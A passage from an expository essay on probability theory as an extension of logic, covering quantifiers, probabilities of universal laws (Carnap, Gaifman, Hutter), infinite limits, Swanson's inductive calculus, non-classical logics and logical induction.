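The order of the quantifiers matters. If ∃y came first, the formula would mean that a single individual is the father of every vertebrate.

Chapman then imagines DNA tests on a creature called Edward. The tests show that Arthur is Edward's father with probability 0.99, that Harold is with probability 0.99, and that the two are the same individual with probability 0.01. The results should reduce our belief that no vertebrate has two fathers, but Chapman holds that reasoning from specific facts to a generalisation is outside the scope of probability theory.

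In this case the rules of probability do give a bound. If Edward is a vertebrate, the generalisation can't be true if Arthur is his father, Harold is his father, and Arthur and Harold are different individuals. Each of these three claims is false with probability 0.01, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.03, and the generalisation can't be more probable than that. But the incompatibility comes from predicate logic, which supports Chapman's wider complaint that people credit probability theory with results that depend on other mathematics.

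*Probability Does Extend Logic*, a 2016 blog reply, found no logical conclusion outside the domain of probability and attributed most of the criticism to notation and the ambiguity of English. Van Horn conceded more in his own reply, *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?* (2017), agreeing that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, which he had thought too obvious to mention. He added that Jaynes was not versed in mathematical logic and had failed to identify which logic "extended logic" extends. In Van Horn's view, the role of predicate logic is to build mathematical models of the world and work out their properties.

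His theorem does cover quantifiers when there is a fixed, finite list of individuals. "For all" then becomes a long "and", and "there is" becomes a long "or". Suppose there are two keys and two locks, and let k₁₂ mean that key 1 opens lock 2, and so on. "Every lock has a key that opens it" becomes

(k₁₁ ∨ k₂₁) ∧ (k₁₂ ∨ k₂₂),

which is true in 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 truth assignments. "Some key opens every lock" becomes

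(k₁₁ ∧ k₁₂) ∨ (k₂₁ ∧ k₂₂),

which is true in 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of them. The second statement implies the first, and its probability is lower, as R4 requires. The same translation repairs the syllogism about Socrates, because "if Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal" is one of the statements that "all men are mortal" joins together.

Chapman's hardest examples put probabilities inside quantifiers, and the quantified statements inside another probability. Snarks and boojums are imaginary creatures, and some snarks are boojums. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that any snark has a probability of 0.4 of being a boojum. Chapman asks what this implies about a particular snark, what happens in the remaining 20 per cent, and whether a true value of 0.400001 would make the statement false.

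We can answer these questions with a latent variable. Suppose snarks have a propensity to be boojums, which is exactly 0.4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next snark is then a boojum with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42. A propensity of 0.400001 makes the original statement false, which is a good reason to state a range instead. The calculation also needs a distribution for the remaining 20 per cent, which Chapman's sentence doesn't include.

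In 1990 Halpern had already published an analysis of first-order logics of probability that gives a definite meaning to formulas in which quantifiers and probabilities are nested in any order, so Chapman's further claim that nobody yet knew what such formulas mean in general goes too far. The real obstacle is proof, because Martín Abadi and Halpern showed that no complete system of proof rules can exist for these languages in their full generality.

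### Universal laws with probability zero

When the list of individuals is infinite, "for all" would need an infinitely long "and", which propositional logic doesn't allow. Carnap dealt with this by calculating the probability of a sentence for the first N individuals and taking the limit as N grows.

Equal weights for all truth assignments give a universal law such as "all N ravens are black" a probability of 1/2ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. Carnap's preferred function c* gives it 1/(N + 1), which tends to zero more slowly. If the first s ravens are black, c* raises this to (s + 1)/(N + 1), which is still small when s is much smaller than N. After a thousand black ravens in a population of a million, the next raven is almost certain to be black, but the probability that all million are black is only about 0.001. In an infinite population, that probability is zero after any finite number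 of black ravens.

Carnap accepted this and argued that people rarely need the law itself. An engineer who relies on a physical law to build a bridge needs it to hold for that bridge and perhaps the next hundred, not everywhere in the universe forever. This describes engineering fairly, but it doesn't distinguish a law that may well be true from one that is almost certainly false somewhere, if both predict the next case equally well.

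Counting has the same effect on statements with several quantifiers. With ten keys and ten locks, the probability that every lock has a key is about 0.99, and the probability that some key opens every lock is about 0.01. As the numbers of keys and locks grow, these probabilities tend to 1 and 0. The computer scientist Ronald Fagin proved in 1976 that if a sentence of predicate logic contains relation symbols but no names or functions, the share of cases in which it is true tends to either 0 or 1 as the domain grows. So for an infinite domain, counting makes every such sentence practically certain to be true or false, even though the premise was empty.

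The logician Haim Gaifman had shown in 1964 how to assign probabilities to quantified sentences without counting. Suppose every individual has a name, and we already have consistent probabilities for all sentences without quantifiers. Gaifman's condition is that

P(there is an x with property B) = the limit of P(a₁ has B, or a₂ has B, … or aₙ has B),

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the names. The probability of "everything has B" is likewise the limit of the probabilities that the first n individuals have it. Gaifman proved that exactly one assignment to all the quantified sentences satisfies this condition and agrees with the probabilities we started from. With nested quantifiers, we take one limit inside another. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended the method in 1966 to languages with infinitely long conjunctions and disjunctions.

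The condition that everything has a name is essential. If some ravens had no names, every named raven could be black while an unnamed one was white, and the limit would overstate the probability of the law.

Gaifman's theorem doesn't favour any particular starting probabilities. If they come from c*, the law about ravens still gets zero, but other starting points avoid this. Suppose we give the law a probability of 0.01 and use c* for the other 0.99. After n black ravens, Bayes' rule makes the probability of the law

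0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/(n + 1)).

This is about 0.5 after a hundred black ravens and 0.91 after a thousand. Van Horn's latent variables have the same effect if the number of possible propensities stays fixed. With K + 1 equally probable propensities, the law has a prior probability of 1/(K + 1) even in an infinite population, because a propensity of 1 makes every raven black.

In 2013 Marcus Hutter and three colleagues looked for probabilities that would let a reasoner confirm any universal law that might be true. The probability of a law after n favourable cases is its initial probability divided by the initial probability of those n cases. Gaifman's condition makes the divisor tend to the law's initial probability as n grows, so the ratio tends to 1, provided that the law's initial probability isn't zero.

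The remaining task is to give a positive probability to every sentence that could be true in a domain where everything has a name. Hutter and colleagues proved that this is possible. One way is to list all these sentences, choose for each one a possible world in which it is true, and give the nth world a weight of 1/2ⁿ. This makes every law learnable, but the weights depend on the order of the list, which logic does not determine, just as it does not determine the value of Carnap's λ.

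### Finite sets and their limits

Jaynes's general rule for infinite problems was to solve the problem first for a finite set of propositions and then see what happens to the answer as the set grows. He accepted an infinite set only as the result of a "well-defined and well-behaved limiting process". A calculation that starts with the infinite set can give different answers depending on which limiting process is used to reach that set.

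Van Horn illustrates the policy with two unknown numbers x and y between 0 and 1. Given that y is less than x², what is the probability that y is also less than (1 − x)²? We can divide the square of possible values into n columns and n rows, use one symbol for each column and each row, and include in the premise that the point lies in exactly one column and one row. Van Horn's formulas then admit only the cells whose upper right-hand corner is on or below the relevant curve. Counting cells gives these results:

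| Columns and rows | Cells that fit the premise | Cells that also fit the query | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 303 | 63 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 3,343 | 793 | 0.24 |

The limit is a ratio of areas. The area under the curve x² is 1/3. The curves x² and (1 − x)² cross at x = 1/2, and the region below both consists of two mirror-image pieces, each of area 1/24. The probability is therefore (1/12) / (1/3) = 1/4.

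Constructing such a grid for every problem would be tedious, so Van Horn proved a theorem that covers a large class of cases at once. If we number the propositional symbols s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, a truth assignment for all of them is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. The sequences that satisfy a given finite formula form a set. We define the size of this set as the share of truth assignments to the formula's symbols that satisfy it, so s₁ has size 1/2 and s₁ ∧ s₂ has size 1/4. Measure theory extends these sizes to many sets that no finite formula can describe.

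Let A and X be any two sets with sizes, where the size of X is not zero. By the theorem, there are finite formulas A₁, A₂, … and X₁, X₂, … that come ever closer to A and X, and P(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) tends to the size of the overlap of A and X divided by the size of X. The proof uses a standard fact of measure theory, that for any such set and any positive ε, some finite formula matches the set except on a region of size less than ε. If ε is smaller than the size of X, the approximate premise is satisfiable. The error in "A and X" is less than 2ε, so the numerator and denominator both approach their correct values as ε shrinks.

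To apply this to numbers between 0 and 1, we let the symbols stand for binary digits. "x is at least 1/2" is then a single symbol, the first digit of x. For two numbers x and y, the sequence alternates between their digits. Every digit is initially as likely to be 0 as 1, which makes x and y uniformly distributed.

That uniformity depends on which quantity the digits represent. If the symbols stood for the digits of x² instead of x, the answer to Van Horn's question would be 1/6 instead of 1/4. The limit theorem guarantees that the finite approximations converge, but it doesn't resolve the cube factory problem, where equal steps of length and equal steps of volume gave different answers.

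The requirement that X have a positive size excludes some important problems. One is Van Horn's own model of learning, in which a propensity and a hidden state determine the colour of each raven. For each raven, half of the available combinations have the wrong colour, so with I ravens the premise has size 1/2ᴵ. This is positive for any finite number of ravens but zero for infinitely many, so the theorem doesn't apply to the whole infinite sequence at once.

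Exact equations are another excluded case. Suppose we learn that x = y and want the probability that x is less than 1/2. If we treat x = y as the limit of "x and y differ by less than ε" as ε goes to zero, all values of x remain equally likely and the answer is 1/2. If we treat it as the limit of "y is within a fraction ε of x", larger values of x allow a wider range of y, and the answer is 1/4. Both limits are well behaved. Jaynes would say that the premise is incomplete until someone states how the equation arose as a limit.

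Unbounded quantities, such as a number that could lie anywhere on the real line, need a different encoding and different sizes. Van Horn also wanted a richer language in which probabilities would still be computable, as he thought appropriate for a logic. He left both tasks for later work.

### Swanson's rules for infinite conjunctions

Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, starts with modern measure-theoretic probability and looks for the logic that matches it, rather than deriving probability from a finite logic and then taking limits. The language is predicate logic with conjunctions of countably many sentences (as many as there are whole numbers). It can express ordinary set theory, and hence any statement of modern mathematics.

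The basic unit is an inductive statement, which consists of a premise X, a sentence A and a number p, and asserts that X supports A to degree p. Nine rules govern the step from some inductive statements to others:

- **Equivalence:** equivalent premises and equivalent sentences can replace each other, and no sentence has two probabilities on one premise.
- **Logical implication:** whatever X implies has probability 1.
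- **Material implication:** if B has probability 1 given A and X, "A implies B" has probability 1 given X.
- **Deductive transitivity:** the consequences of a sentence with probability 1 also have probability 1, and the sentence keeps that value on any stronger premise in use.
- **Addition:** the sum rule for sentences that exclude each other.
- **Multiplication:** the product rule.
- **Continuity:** if each sentence in an infinite sequence implies the next, their probabilities tend to the probability that at least one is true.
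- **Inductive extension:** if every way of filling in the missing probabilities gives a sentence the same value, we may infer that value.
- **Deductive extension:** adding sentences that already have probability 1 to a premise changes nothing.

The continuity rule is the assumption from which Terenin and Draper had obtained countable additivity, and it has the same effect here.

Inductive extension is the least familiar rule. Suppose A, B and "A if and only if B" all have probability q, and nothing else is given. If "A and B" has probability c, then "neither A nor B" has probability 1 − 2q + c. These are the two ways "A if and only if B" can be true, so their probabilities add up to q, which gives c = (3q − 1)/2. When q is 1/2, the rule lets us infer that c is 1/4. When q is 1/4, c would be negative, which is impossible. We find this contradiction when we try to assign "A and B" a probability,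 but not through any single application of the earlier rules, because "A and B" starts without one.

Unlike Van Horn's plausibility function, these rules often leave a sentence without a probability. For example, P(A) = 1/2 and P(B) = 1/2 alone imply only that the probability of "A and B" is at most 1/2. The starting values are assumptions, and their consequences follow from the rules.

A model in Swanson's system is a collection of possible structures with a probability measure over them, where a structure is a set of individuals with definite relations and functions. An inductive statement is derivable by the nine rules exactly when it holds in every model of the assumptions, given some conditions on how the premises are connected. This is the main theorem, a counterpart of Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem for ordinary predicate logic. Every probability space with its random variables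 corresponds to such a model, so the calculus covers all of standard probability theory, including the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem.

In these models a sentence counts as satisfied if it has probability 1, even if it fails in some of the structures. A set of sentences can therefore be satisfiable when no single structure makes them all true. One such set describes an endless series of coin tosses and contains, for every infinite sequence of heads and tails, the sentence "the results are not exactly this sequence". The tosses must produce some sequence, so one of these sentences must be false in any structure. But if the coin is fair, each sentence has probability 1, so a model satisfies them all. Van Horn's R4 would treat a possibility with probability zero as refuted, whereas Swanson's logic allows a possibility to have probability zero without being impossible.

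Swanson adopts the sum and product rules without trying to justify them. They can be defended indirectly, since completeness fixes the rules once one accepts this notion of satisfaction as the right one for the language. But that notion already uses a probability measure, and someone who prefers belief functions would want a different kind of model. The completeness theorem therefore can't settle a dispute with Shafer or Norton as Cox hoped to.

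The system does make the principle of indifference precise. An exchange of symbols replaces names with names and relations with relations of the same kind. If A follows from X, then the exchanged version of A follows from the exchanged version of X. The principle extends this to probabilities, so the probability of A on X must equal the probability of the exchanged A on the exchanged X. If the exchange turns X into something equivalent to X, then A and its exchanged version are equally probable on X. This is Jaynes's relabelling argument again. Swanson points out that Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard foundation of measure-theoretic probability, can't express it because a bare probability space contains events but no sentences with symbols to exchange.

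The principle is weaker than R1 to R4. Exchanging symbols never turns a symbol into its own negation, so the principle allows a reasoner to give every bare symbol a probability of 0.3, which R2 rules out. Swanson applies the principle to coloured balls, a point on a rod and Bertrand's chord. In the chord problem, an exchange must preserve everything in the premise about the circle and the chord, so any symmetry depends on how the premise describes them.

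### Other logics

All these systems build on classical logic. The philosopher Mark Colyvan objected in 2004 that Cox's theorem presupposes the law of excluded middle, according to which "A or not A" is always true. According to Van Horn, Colyvan was objecting to the requirement that classically equivalent propositions have equal plausibility.

Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer, rejects the law of excluded middle because it identifies truth with proof. "Not A" then means that a proof of A is impossible. Suppose nobody has proved A yet, but somebody will next year. Today neither A nor "not A" is established. Since "not A" can never become true, "not not A" is already true. So A and "not not A" are not equivalent, and Cox's equation S(S(x)) = x is no longer justified.

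Probabilities can still exist in such a logic. Suppose the possibilities that A is "already proved", "proved later" or "never provable" each have probability 1/3. Then A and "not A" each have probability 1/3, and "A or not A" has probability only 2/3. These probabilities resemble belief functions, which also let the values for a proposition and its negation add up to less than 1.

Van Horn answered that he aims to extend classical propositional logic and does not attempt to address intuitionistic logic. His uniqueness claim is therefore limited to classical logic. Probability is the only extension of it that meets his requirements, and someone who rejects the law of excluded middle for a subject has no reason to apply the theorem there.

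Quantum physics suggests another departure from classical logic, in which the distributive law fails. For statements about a photon's polarisation, we can represent "the photon passes a filter at this angle" by a line through the origin of a plane. "Not" turns the line through 90 degrees, "and" takes the overlap of two lines, and "or" takes the smallest line or plane that contains both. Let A be the line at 45 degrees and B the line at 0 degrees. "B or not B" is the whole plane, so "A and (B or not B)" is A. But A meets B and "not B" only at the origin, which represents impossibility, so "(A and B) or (A and not B)" is impossible, even though the distributive law makes the two formulas equivalent in classical logic.

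The usual rules of probability fail in this logic. They imply that P(A) = P(A ∧ B) + P(A ∧ ¬B), which would be zero here. By the same reasoning, P(¬A) would also be zero, although P(A) and P(¬A) should add up to 1.

Grillo (2026), in *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, takes a step towards a version of Cox's reasoning that allows for such cases. Grillo starts with any system of propositions that has suitable operations for "and", "or" and "not", even if it violates the distributive law, and asks which propositions describe the same experiment repeated many times.

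For a classical experiment, it is straightforward to build propositions about repeated trials. With two throws of a die, we start with propositions of the form "the first result is in this set and the second is in that set" and combine them with "or". For example, "the throws match" combines six such propositions, one for each number. Without the distributive law, it is not obvious how "or" and "not" should act on repeated trials. Grillo constructs a system for any number of repetitions, even infinitely many, and shows that any other acceptable system can be obtained from it by treating some of its propositions as the same. Grillo's system obeys the distributive law exactly when the system for a single trial does.

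The work contains no new version of Cox's theorem. Grillo plans to use the construction in a later study of Cox's "reasonable expectation" on these general systems.

### Theorems nobody has proved yet

Even within classical logic, the requirement that equivalent formulas have equal plausibility is hard to meet. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat believed that 2³² + 1 (4,294,967,297) was prime. Leonhard Euler later found that it equals 641 × 6,700,417.

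We can put the question into propositional logic. Let 32 symbols stand for the binary digits of a number x and another 32 for those of y, and let M be the formula that encodes x × y = 4,294,967,297. Neither x nor y can be as large as the product, so any truth assignment that satisfies M gives a factorisation into two smaller numbers. Exactly two of the 2⁶⁴ truth assignments satisfy M, one for each order of the factors. Given a tautology, R1 to R4 therefore require M to have a probability of 1/2⁶³. If the number were prime, the probability would be zero. So anyone who gives M the right probability already knows the answer to Fermat's question.

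An ideal reasoner is certain of every tautology and every consequence of the premise, so it can't be uncertain about a theorem that nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. It conflicts with one of Cox's motivating examples, Hardy's judgement about sums of cubes. If the premise includes the axioms of arithmetic and they imply an answer, that answer has probability 1, even if nobody has found the proof.

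It also conflicts with Pólya's pattern, in which verifying a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible. If that consequence follows from the axioms, it already had probability 1, so verifying it can't raise the conjecture's probability.

A partial remedy is to leave the axioms out. If the premise is only that A implies B, learning B does make A more probable, as with "six" and "even" on a die. But the reasoner then has to ignore most of what the symbols mean. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute are easier to deal with. Swanson suggests giving such a sentence an intermediate probability and exploring what follows, which doesn't conflict with any theorem.

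In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a more systematic approach in *Logical Induction*. They describe a computer program that assigns a probability to every sentence each day, while another process gradually proves theorems. They treat the probabilities as market prices for shares, where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling shares that a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

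The requirement is that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The profits are assessed under every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far don't exclude. This relaxes Ramsey's standard by considering only bets that someone could find in a reasonable time. Under Ramsey's standard, any set of bets that guaranteed a loss counted against a person, even if finding the bets required a proof that nobody could complete.

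Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this requirement. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders and uses a fixed-point theorem to choose prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. Equivalent sentences may have different prices at first, but the prices converge, and in the limit they obey the rules of probability and give every theorem probability 1.

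If a fast procedure generates a series of theorems, the program also comes to give each new theorem a probability close to 1 as it appears, even if the proofs take far longer to find. If no fast method can detect a pattern in distant digits of π, the program learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10 until someone calculates the actual one. The ordinary rules of probability would require 0 or 1 from the start.

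These guarantees concern the long run, not how good the probability assigned to a particular sentence is at any given time, and the program is far too slow to use. Many different programs also satisfy the requirement, and before the limit they can disagree about any unproved sentence. So logical induction gives a principled way to be uncertain about theorems, but it doesn't provide the unique probabilities that Van Horn's theorem does.

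For propositional formulas, a computer can in principle always find those numbers by checking every truth assignment. But 300 symbols have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ truth assignments, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting a formula's satisfying assignments is among the hardest problems in the class #P. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for these problems, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

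Counting satisfying assignments can be hard even when a formula is obviously satisfiable. Suppose the premise is a list of statements of the form "a or b", without any negations. Making every symbol true satisfies all of them. But the probability of a single symbol is the fraction of satisfying assignments in which it is true, and Valiant showed that counting satisfying assignments is as hard for these lists as for formulas in general.
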